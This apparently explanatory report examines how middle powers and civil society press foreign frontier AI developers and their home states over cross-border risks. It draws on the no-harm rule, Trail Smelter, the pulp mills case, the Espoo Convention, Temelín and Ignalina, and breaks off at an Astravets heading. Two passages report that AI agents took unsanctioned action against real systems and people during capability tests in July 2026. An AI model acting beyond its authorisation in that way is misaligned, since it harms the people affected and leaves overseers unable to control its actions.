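# How governments and civil society press foreign AI developers to manage risks that cross borders

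## Why AI risk crosses borders, and what an outside government can do about it

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can write text and software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer for a user. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable models, and people in almost every country use them. Governments elsewhere have little say over how those companies test their models or when they release them, yet their citizens may suffer if something goes wrong. Governments have faced a similar problem for about a century with factory smoke, acid rain and nuclear plants near a border.

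### Few developers, harm anywhere

There are few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general models, mainly because the work costs so much. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts. Staying at the frontier costs far more. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

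Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The two countries are closer in the number of notable models they produce. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 59 American and 35 Chinese models in 2025. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model under Californian law.

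An AI model works equally well wherever there is a connection, unlike smoke, which thins out with distance. Much of a model's behaviour also comes from its training, and every product that other companies build on it inherits that behaviour. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choices of training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear in any country the model reaches. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes an accident in which a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. Local courts can reach the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American company is liable.

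Misuse can involve still more countries, since an attacker in one may use a model from a second against a hospital in a third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *Open-weight models* are harder to contain because their developers publish the parameters. Anyone can run a copy, remove the safeguards and work unobserved, and nobody can recall the model.

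*Loss of control* means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities for this. Smaller-scale warnings have appeared since then. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Because these events happened during testing, a country could not have avoided them by keeping the finished product off its market.

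### Home states, affected states and the reach of law

The *home state* is the country whose law governs a developer and which could order it to change. An *affected state* is a country exposed to harm from an activity outside its jurisdiction. The UN's International Law Commission made the same distinction, between a "State of origin" and a "State likely to be affected", in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), and added that the two need not share a border. A country can be both at once. The United States, for example, is home to most frontier developers and is also exposed to Chinese models. *Middle powers* have economic or diplomatic weight but no leading developer, so they are almost always affected states. Schwab and colleagues say these countries have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

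A state's *jurisdiction* is its legal authority over people, things and events. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* separates the authority to make rules from the authority to enforce them. States make rules on several accepted grounds. The most secure is *territory*, which covers what happens on a state's own soil. *Nationality* covers its citizens and the companies incorporated there, even when they act abroad. A developer's home state can normally regulate it on both grounds.

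An affected state usually has to argue from *effects*, meaning the harm that conduct abroad does at home. The United States and the EU have used this ground against foreign cartels that raised prices for their consumers, and they clashed over such claims for much of the later twentieth century. Ryngaert thinks an effect alone is too weak a basis for criminal law, partly because nobody can foresee every law in the world. A protective principle applies to foreign acts that threaten a state's security or the working of its government, traditionally a short list of offences such as espionage and counterfeiting. Claims based on the victim's nationality are more contested and seldom go beyond criminal law.

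A state with a large market can get around part of this difficulty by setting conditions on what companies sell there. A foreign company that wants to sell in that market may have to change what it does at home. EU data protection law influenced American technology firms in this way, and the EU AI Act takes the same approach. An *extraterritorial law* attaches consequences to conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) links the spread of extraterritorial claims to multinational companies and the internet, among other causes. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the planned bill cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. It proposes this as a backstop and recommends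 that Britain otherwise rely on credible foreign regulators.

A government generally cannot enforce its laws inside another country. Its officials cannot search an office or seize records there without that country's consent. They can act against a foreign developer's staff, assets and sales in their own country, but if the developer has none there, they need help from its home government.

### A precaution that nobody takes

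Even a home state with full authority may have little reason to use it. Suppose a precaution, such as longer testing before release, costs the home state $30 billion and prevents an expected harm of $100 billion (the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage). The home state would bear $20 billion of that harm, and other countries would bear $80 billion. Only the proportions matter.

| What happens | Home state | Other countries | World |
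| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No precaution | −20 | −80 | −100 |
| Precaution | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Precaution, with a payment of 40 from outside | +10 | −40 | −30 |
| No precaution, with a penalty of 15 from outside | −35 | −80 | −115 |

The precaution would cost the home state 30 and save it only 20, so without outside pressure it declines, even though the world as a whole would gain 70. Any outside payment between 10 and 80 would cover the home state's loss and leave both sides better off. A penalty above 10 for going without the precaution would also change the decision, provided the home state believes it would be imposed. Outsiders have to hand over a payment, whereas a penalty that succeeds never has to be imposed.

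Outsiders may still fail to make an offer. If the 80 falls equally on ten countries, each stands to lose 8, so none will pay 10 alone. They would have to pool their money, and each would rather the others paid.

The example assumes that everyone knows the risk. The 100 might represent a one-in-a-hundred chance of damage worth 10,000. A home government that puts the chance at one in a thousand expects a loss at home of only 2, and wants at least 28 from outside before it acts. If new evidence raised its estimate to two in a hundred, its own expected loss would be 40 and it would take the precaution without being asked. Estimates of AI risk can differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Developers also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

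The example also leaves out rivalry between home states. If the United States fears that a delay will let China gain ground, or China fears the reverse, the precaution costs the home state more than 30. If the lost lead adds 40, the home state needs more than 50 from outside. If it adds more than 70, the home state needs more than outsiders would willingly pay. The precaution may also achieve less, because a rival's model could do the same damage. An agreement between the rivals would help with both problems, but it has its own risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several, including that joint safety research may improve a rival's strategic capabilities, and that modelling cyber risk together may require each side to reveal how its own infrastructure works.

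Finally, benefits cross borders as well as harms. People abroad use these models in healthcare, research and education, so they lose some of those benefits when a release is delayed as a precaution. If that loss is worth 50 to them, their net gain from the delay drops from 80 to 30, and so does the most they would pay for it. An affected state may therefore have good reason to press for a cheaper safeguard instead of a later release.

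### Whom to press, and by what means

Outsiders can press the developer or its home government. A developer can change a product within days, but it can later reverse the change, which does not bind other developers. A home government can bind every developer on its territory, but its decisions are slower and more political. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power strategy whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, doubts that either approach can achieve much with frontier AI. He thinks the US government treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative, and that outside states would do better to govern how people use the models within their own borders.

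An outside government can try to change the other side's beliefs about the risk through test results, scientific reports or private diplomacy, which takes little effort when the other side is only misinformed. The government can also appeal to the no-harm rule of customary international law, under which a state must try to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that under human rights law, a state that fails to act on a threat to life arising on its territory is also responsible when that threat reaches people in another state, even if the source is an AI system that no human controls. Neither legal argument changes the incentives of a government that acknowledges the risk and prefers to take it.

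Publicity puts new pressure on a developer or government by worrying its customers, investors, employees or voters. It suits civil society groups, which cannot shut a developer out of a market. It works only if somebody finds out what happened and the target cares what the people who hear about it think.

Market access is the main lever of large economies. It can change a developer's conduct everywhere if one set of practices for all customers is cheaper than two, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Whether this holds for AI is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the fuller documentation, and another that safety measures built into the model are too expensive to vary by country. The difference matters to an affected state because extra documentation for its own customers does not prevent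 an attack launched from elsewhere. Governments can also use market access to press one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal in which an international body would certify countries' compliance with AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, because it would have to pay for the damage. If a developer faced the sums in the table and expected to compensate every victim abroad, the extra 80 would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If victims abroad could recover only a tenth of their losses, liability would add 8, and the total of 28 would still be less than the precaution costs. A low figure is plausible given the obstacles Tran describes: claimants must establish which country's courts and law apply, then trace the harm through an opaque model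 and a chain of companies. The largest disasters could also cause more damage than any private company could pay for.

An outside government can pay by covering part of the cost of testing instead of giving cash. The Commission's draft articles list each side's readiness to contribute to prevention as one factor in a fair settlement. Critics object that such payments reward whoever creates the danger, and that a state might neglect a precaution in order to be paid for taking it. In most current AI proposals the benefits go the other way, with leading states sharing AI resources so that others will join an agreement.

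Linkage ties AI safety to something else the home state wants, such as trade, military cooperation or supplies. Some outside economies have a lot of leverage. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The textbook chapter *International Governance* describes how American limits on chip exports to China rely on the Netherlands and Japan, which control key steps in production. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan also depend on the United States for their security, so they could lose more than they gain from linkage.

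A threat is a warning that the target will suffer a loss, such as from a ban, a tariff or a lawsuit, unless it changes course. Suppose an affected state threatens to bar a model, and a ban would make the home state lose 15 and the affected state's own users lose 25. The threat is large enough to work, since the home state would lose only 10 by changing course. But if the home state ignores the threat, the affected state loses 25 by carrying it out and may prevent none of the harm. A home government that knows this has reason to wait. The threat is easier to believe if the affected state has a reputation for following through or a law that requires its officials to act.

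Notification and consultation can support any of these means. *Notification* warns an affected state of a planned hazard or an accident so that it can object or prepare, and a *notification agreement* requires or allows a party to give such a warning. *Consultation* gives the affected state a chance to negotiate over precautions before the home state decides. Under the Commission's draft articles, a home state that finds a risk of significant harm abroad must send its assessment to the affected state and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. If the talks fail, the home state may still go ahead, as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, which for a frontier model could cover most of what an affected state would want to know.

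## The Trail Smelter case and the duty not to harm neighbours

The no-harm rule belongs to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Its best-known source is a dispute from the 1920s and 1930s, when smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in the Canadian province of British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The two governments took the dispute to arbitration, and lawyers have cited the outcome ever since when harm crosses a border. Some now argue that the same rule already obliges states to regulate AI.

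### Smoke in the Columbia valley

The smelter stood in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles north of the border, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). Its Canadian owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, enlarged the plant and built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927. Sulphur in the ore escaped as sulphur dioxide, which injures crops and trees, and the valley air carried it south into the United States.

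A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes had done harm and paid some landowners over the next two years. Those private settlements stopped after August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the American government had raised the matter with Canada, and the two had referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body for boundary questions. The commission's reports on such disputes bind neither side.

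In the International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), the six commissioners valued all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. They also wanted the company to keep reducing its fumes until they did no damage in the United States. The company was already building plants to turn the sulphur into sulphuric acid. It told the commissioners that the plants would capture about 35% of the sulphur and cost more than $10 million, most of it already spent.

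In 1933 the United States complained that damage was continuing, and it later objected to the commissioners' definition of damage, which excused the company from preventing occasional harm in unusual weather. In April 1935 the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932. A tribunal with a Belgian chairman and one member from each country would decide whether the smelter had done damage since then, how much compensation to award and how the smelter should run in future.

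Before the tribunal heard any evidence, Canada had accepted international responsibility for the damage, agreed to the choice of judges and promised to carry out their decision. The tribunal had to settle amounts and remedies, without needing to compel an unwilling government to take part.

In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for damage to land between 1932 and October 1937. It rejected American claims for lost trade, the violation of US sovereignty and the cost of the government's investigations. Together with the earlier $350,000, the payments came to about 4% of what the company expected to spend on cleaner equipment.

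The company had cut its emissions well before the tribunal first met in June 1937:

| Year | Sulphur released per month (tons) | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1924 | 4,700 | |
| 1926 | 9,000 | First formal complaint |
| 1930 | 10,000 | Last hearings of the joint commission |
| 1931 | 7,200 | Commission reports; three acid plants installed |
| 1932 | 3,400 | |
| 1933 | 4,000 | United States complains again |
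| 1935 | 6,800 | Agreement to arbitrate |
| 1936 | 5,600 | Work on capturing sulphur from the zinc smelter |
| 1937 (to July) | 4,750 | Tribunal inspects the plant |

Poor trade during the Depression explains part of the fall in emissions up to 1932, and they rose again until 1935. Still, by the time the commissioners reported, the company had paid for most of the acid plants even though nobody had ordered it to act. It also built a plant to make ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser, so part of the spending went towards a product it could sell.

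The tribunal itself contributed a set of operating rules for the smelter. In 1938 it decided it knew too little about the valley's air to write permanent ones, so it set a trial period lasting until October 1940, run by two scientists whose costs Canada paid. Their team tracked the gas with balloons, aeroplanes and automatic recorders. They found that on calm nights the gas collected high above the valley floor, then came down when the morning sun warmed the ground, reaching places many miles apart almost at once.

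The final award of 1941 set hourly limits on sulphur that varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence. The smelter could release at most 11 tons an hour, compared with an average of nearly 14 in 1930. Around dawn, when there was little turbulence and the wind was unfavourable, its roasting plants could release none. If a recorder six miles downstream showed too much gas in an unfavourable wind, the smelter had to cut back further. It also had to send both governments a monthly account of its sulphur. After 1942 either government could ask a panel of scientists to change the rules.

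The tribunal wanted the smelter to stay open. It rejected an American proposal for a fixed payment whenever the gas passed a certain concentration, because it thought this would hamper the plant unnecessarily. Any damage that occurred despite the rules would still require compensation, but only once the two governments had arranged how to handle claims. The tribunal found no damage between October 1937 and October 1940.

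The case is famous for one paragraph of the 1941 award, in which the tribunal wrote that under international law "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, including Georgia's suit over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee.

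Canada had reasons to cooperate that a country that is home to AI developers may lack. As the tribunal observed, an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so both countries gained from a fair rule. Most countries exposed to American AI have no developer of their own whose mistakes could hurt the United States in the same way.

Consent also limited what the arbitration could cover. The United States had complained that slag from the smelter was polluting the Columbia River, but it produced no evidence and the tribunal made no finding. In 2004 two members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation sued the smelter's owner over the river pollution in an American court. They relied on an American clean-up law and did not need Canada's agreement.

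### From fumes to a general duty

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied a wider version of the duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. They awarded Britain nearly £844,000, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

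The usual modern wording of the duty appears in Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under this principle, states have a right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The declaration is not a treaty, but in 1996 the ICJ confirmed that this responsibility is part of international law.

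The International Law Commission (2001) set out the duty in nineteen draft articles with a commentary. Under the articles, the home state must require its permission for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, including activities that began before it accepted the rules. It must base its decision to grant permission on an assessment of the possible harm, and the duties to notify and consult other states follow from that assessment. The commission's web page on *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no UN treaty based on the articles, so they bind states only where they match customary international law.

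The standard throughout is *due diligence*. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but an accident alone does not mean it has broken the rule. The commission described this as the care expected of a good government and made it proportional to the danger, so an ultra-hazardous activity calls for much stricter supervision than an ordinary factory. The care must also keep up with technology and science. The test is whether a properly informed observer would have seen the risk, not whether the state actually did.

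A government cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. The commission recalled the Alabama arbitration of 1872, in which the United States sought compensation from Britain because British shipyards had supplied warships to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators thought this standard too narrow and criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to strengthen inadequate laws. The same reasoning would apply to a home state with no AI statute.

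Two limits in the 2001 articles matter for AI. The first is that the harm must be *significant*, which the commission placed above "detectable" but below "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something such as health, property or industry. Both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of moderate harm qualify.

The other limit is that the harm must come from the activity's *physical consequences*. The commission wanted to exclude damage that one country's monetary or economic policy does to another, so it required the activity to cause the harm through the laws of nature, with no policy decision in between. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles would cover an accidental explosion but not a later decision to use the weapons in war.

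### What happens when a state breaks the rules

The main test of the procedural duties was a dispute over two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty required each country to tell a joint river commission about projects that might harm the other. Uruguay gave the two mills their initial environmental permits in October 2003 and February 2005 without telling the commission, which had asked for information several times. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after issuing the permits.

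Uruguay argued that the companies had told the river commission about their plans. The International Court of Justice (2010) ruled that information from a company cannot replace the notice a state is obliged to give. The state must also give notice before it decides whether a project is environmentally acceptable, while the neighbour can still influence the assessment. A government that learned of a dangerous AI model from the developer's own announcement could likewise complain that the developer's home state had failed to notify it, if a treaty between the two states contained a similar duty.

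Argentina won very little from this. The International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, but decided that the finding was a sufficient remedy. It found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river itself. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, quotes the judges' finding of "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence over the pollution. One mill had been running since 2007 and continued to operate.

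Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the division between procedural and substantive duties artificial and blame it for leaving Argentina without compensation. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, is more positive because the Court tied notification to due diligence, which made it harder to dismiss as a formality. Both views can be right, since the judgment made the duty clearer but also showed governments that they can break it without owing compensation.

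Other forms of pressure had more visible effects. The company behind the second mill gave up its site on the river in 2006, while Argentine protesters were blocking bridges between the two countries. After the judgment, the two governments agreed to monitor the remaining mill together through the river commission.

The Court reached a similar result in December 2015, when it decided *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* together with a claim Nicaragua had brought in return. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River, close to the border, without first assessing its effects on Nicaragua. Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from doing so, but the judges disagreed. They held that general international law required an assessment, even without a treaty like the one on the River Uruguay. But Nicaragua could not prove that sediment from the road had done significant harm, and the Court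 again granted only a declaration.

The same judgment did lead to compensation for Costa Rica. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay it about $379,000, mostly for expenses and partly for environmental damage. The award was for Nicaragua's unlawful activities on Costa Rican territory, so the judges did not need to consider how carefully Nicaragua had supervised activities within its own borders.

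In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court extended the duty to the climate. It held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, a standard it called stringent. A state can break the duty by failing to regulate private companies. The judges rejected the argument that greenhouse gases come from too many countries for any one of them to be responsible. To obtain compensation, however, an injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss.

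### The case for an existing duty to regulate AI

Three law professors in Hong Kong set out the fullest version of this argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and limit it to human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is and that most experts who warn of it do not call it probable. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

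The professors start with the *precautionary principle*, which holds that where harm may be grave and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay prevention. The principle comes from environmental law, but they argue that it has become a general principle of international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence. They add the duty to protect the right to life under human rights law, and argue that the two together already require states to regulate AI, without a new treaty.

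The human rights step has some support outside their article. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that the right to life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats and that states must consider how activities on their territory affect the lives of people elsewhere. Unlike the 2001 articles, this reasoning does not require a physical link between the activity and the harm.

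The legal basis for these duties is weakest in the countries where the leading AI developers are based. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified it, but has long maintained that the covenant binds it only within its own territory. The United States has also resisted treating precaution as a rule of law, and prefers to call it an approach. In the pulp mills case, the ICJ said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay.

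The 2001 articles lead to a similar result because they cover a low probability of disastrous harm. According to the commission's commentary, due diligence may call for precaution before the science is certain, and states must look for dangerous activities on their territory, not just supervise those they already know about. The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems during tests, make it harder for a home state to call such a risk unforeseeable.

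### Objections and replies

Much of the harm that people fear from AI passes through information and human choices, so it is doubtful that such harm counts as a physical consequence. Suppose a criminal uses an American model to attack a hospital's computers in another country. The patients' injuries are physical, but the criminal's decision comes between the model and the injuries, much like the decision to use stockpiled weapons. An AI agent that broke into the hospital's systems on its own would be closer to the accidental explosion, though lawyers could still dispute whether software has the physical quality that the commission required.

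One reply is that the commission adopted this limit to keep its project manageable, and that the older customary duty is broader. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) supports the broader reading. It is a restatement of international law by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia had invited, and it applies the Corfu Channel duty to cyberattacks launched from a state's territory. The experts agreed that the harm to the other state could be serious without physical damage.

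But most of them rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. In their view, a state must act once it knows of a particular operation, but need not monitor its networks for one. That would help a country that asks the United States to shut down an AI agent already attacking it, but not one that wants the model tested before release. Governments disagree even about this narrower duty. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider it binding in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel have doubted that there is enough state practice to establish it.

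Causation would also be hard to prove. At Trail, both governments ran automatic gas recorders for years and exposed plants to sulphur dioxide in experiments, and their experts still disagreed about what was killing the trees. A state affected by AI would have no comparable evidence unless the developer or its home government handed over records. Tran describes reforms that address this problem for individual victims, including legal presumptions that an AI system was defective unless the company proves otherwise, but no such presumption exists in claims between states.

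An affected state can avoid part of this problem by complaining about procedure. Costa Rica broke the law by skipping an assessment, and Nicaragua could establish that without proving any damage. By the same reasoning, a country could object that a home state had let a developer release a model without assessing the danger to people abroad. If it won, it could expect a declaration but probably no money.

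Significance is easier to show for some AI harms than for others. An attack that cuts off a region's electricity would count as significant. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people might do more damage in total, but that damage would be hard to measure. Nobody disputes the size of the harm from extinction, but experts disagree about how likely it is, so a court would have no obvious "properly informed observer" to rely on.

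Even a court that accepted the duty would have to decide how much regulation is enough. In the pulp mills case, the judges could compare the mill with water standards that both countries had agreed. AI has few agreed technical standards, so a home state could argue that voluntary testing by its developers already amounts to reasonable effort. The notification rules also fit AI badly. Their drafters were thinking of projects that put a few neighbours at risk, whereas a widely available model puts nearly every country at risk. The wait for replies, which can last up to six months, could also be longer than the time between many developers' releases.

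Some lawyers would avoid the argument about reasonable effort through *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm regardless of fault. The clearest example between states is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a country that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

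States have been unwilling to accept this as a general rule. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes an earlier draft that would have made the home state strictly liable. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. After the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where a subsidiary of an American company ran the plant, developing countries also worried that they might be held responsible for dangers that a foreign multinational controlled and understood better than they did. The International Law Commission separated prevention from compensation in 1992 and adopted principles on compensation in 2006. These principles are also not binding, and they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they too are limited to physical consequences.

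Tran looks instead to schemes for particular industries. Nuclear operators, for instance, carry insurance up to a ceiling, and governments may cover losses above it. A similar fund for AI could pay victims abroad without proof of which company in a long supply chain was at fault. Tran doubts that rival governments would agree to one, and asks why taxpayers should insure a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. A taxpayer-funded scheme would also do little to make developers more careful, unless developers had to contribute more when they took greater risks.

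These legal claims also need a court that can hear them. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, either for that case or in advance. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for rebels there, and China has not given general consent. An affected state would therefore need a treaty that sends the dispute to the ICJ, or an agreement like the one Canada signed in 1935.

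An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states it concerns. The UN General Assembly can request one, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there. A group of law students started the campaign for the climate opinion, the Pacific island state of Vanuatu led it, and the Assembly adopted the request without a vote in March 2023. A group of middle powers could similarly campaign for the Assembly to ask the Court what states owe one another over AI. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule applies to AI.

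## Neighbours against nuclear plants near their borders

A country that objects to a neighbour's nuclear reactor usually has no damage to point to, whereas the Trail smelter had already damaged farms when the United States complained about it. The reactor may never hurt anyone, but one severe accident could drive people in the next country from their homes. The home state can answer that its own engineers consider the plant safe. Europe has had several such disputes and has a treaty on how governments must consult each other before anyone builds.

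### How the Espoo Convention works

Governments adopted the Espoo Convention in Finland in 1991. It came into force in 1997 and has 45 parties, most of them in Europe. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the text as *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017).

The convention applies to a list of 22 kinds of project, including nuclear power stations of any size, oil refineries, motorways, large dams and pig farms with more than 3,000 places. Its duties begin when a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Two states can also agree to treat an unlisted project in the same way.

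The home state must notify the affected state as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. If the affected state does not reply in time, the remaining duties lapse. If the home state sends no notice, a country that thinks it is at risk can ask for information. If the two disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can ask three experts for a non-binding opinion. Separate treaties written after Chernobyl cover warnings once an accident has happened.

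Before it authorises the project, the home state must produce an impact study. The study must cover the likely effects, the measures to limit them and the gaps in knowledge. It must also consider reasonable alternatives, such as another site, and the option of not building. People across the border must get the same opportunity to comment as the home state's public. The two governments then consult on alternatives and safeguards, within a period they agree at the start. The International Court of Justice has since held that general international law can require an impact study even without a treaty.

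The home state still makes the decision, and the affected state cannot veto it. The home state must take "due account" of the study, the comments and the consultations, and send the affected state its reasons.

A government that thinks another has broken these rules can complain to the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee. The committee gathers information from both sides and drafts a decision, which all the parties consider at their regular meetings. According to a 2023 report by the committee, it worked on a case about Azerbaijan without the member Azerbaijan had nominated. The convention describes this review as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", and the committee cannot fine a government or stop a project. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice or to binding arbitration only if both states have accepted that route.

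### Temelín

Temelín is a Czech plant with two Soviet-designed reactors, 60 kilometres from Austria. When the first reactor was starting up in 2000, Austrian activists blockaded the border. Austrian officials warned that they could stall the Czech Republic's entry into the European Union unless the Czechs dealt with their safety concerns, as RFE/RL (2000) reported. The threat was serious because a country can join only if every existing member approves.

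The two heads of government met in Melk, Austria, on 12 December 2000, with the EU's enlargement commissioner as mediator. After nearly seven hours, the Czechs agreed to new safety and environmental studies and an early-warning system. They also promised not to begin commercial operation until the studies were complete. In return, the blockades were to end. The agreement did not stop the start-up tests, and by late 2001 the Czech regulator was allowing the plant to run at 90% of full output, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *At last an agreement on Temelin*.

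Negotiations on EU membership are divided into chapters by subject, and Austria held up the Czech Republic's energy chapter for much of 2001. On 29 November it agreed to let the chapter close in exchange for seven safety commitments. Austria also wanted the deal in the Czech accession treaty, where the EU's court could have enforced it. Britain, Sweden and Finland, which had nuclear plants of their own, opposed this, as the Austrian chancellor admitted in Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration*. Austria and the Czech Republic had to settle for a joint declaration. After the Czech Republic joined in 2004, Austria could no longer threaten to block its membership.

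The pressure had a limited effect on the plant itself. According to the Czech nuclear regulator's *Position of the Czech Republic on the recommendations* (SUJB, 2001), the large design improvements came before start-up and were a condition for it, so the Melk agreement cannot have caused them. In June 2001 a group of EU nuclear experts recommended two further steps. The more urgent was to show that a burst steam pipe would not break the pipes beside it, and the other was to show that certain safety valves would work when water mixed with the steam.

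The Czech side set a deadline of September 2002 for re-examining both issues. Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected* reports that the regulator planned to classify the pipes as strong enough that nobody needed to assume a break. This would improve the evidence for the plant's safety more than it would improve the plant itself. Austria also gained a hotline and regular access to safety information, but both reactors went into service.

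### Ignalina

The EU demanded much more of Lithuania, making closure of the Ignalina nuclear plant a condition of membership. The plant supplied most of the country's electricity, but its two reactors were of the type that exploded at Chernobyl. The EU promised to help pay for the closure, and a protocol to Lithuania's accession treaty contained both commitments. Lithuania had to close one reactor by the end of 2004 and the other by the end of 2009, and it met both deadlines.

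The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1990/2006* (2006) gives early sums of €285 million for 2004 to 2006 and €837 million for 2007 to 2013, some of it for replacement power and energy efficiency. The total will reach €2.2 billion by the end of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025). That is about €760 for each person in Lithuania.

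The second closure is more telling because Lithuania had by then been an EU member for more than five years, so membership could no longer be withheld. In a referendum in October 2008, a large majority of voters wanted to keep the remaining reactor open for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government still closed the reactor. The accession treaty made the closure binding under EU law, and the treaty protocol that required it was also the basis for the aid.

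The money was less effective at getting the reactors dismantled. Bulgaria and Slovakia had also accepted closures as a condition of entry, and the European Court of Auditors (2016) found that the EU's funding in all three countries had not created the right incentives to do the work on time and cost-effectively. Under the 2006 rules, the EU could pay the full cost of some measures. In June 2026 the member governments provisionally agreed to cap its share at 86% from 2028, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme* (2026). A cap gives countries more reason to finish on time because they have to pay part of the cost themselves.

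### Astravets

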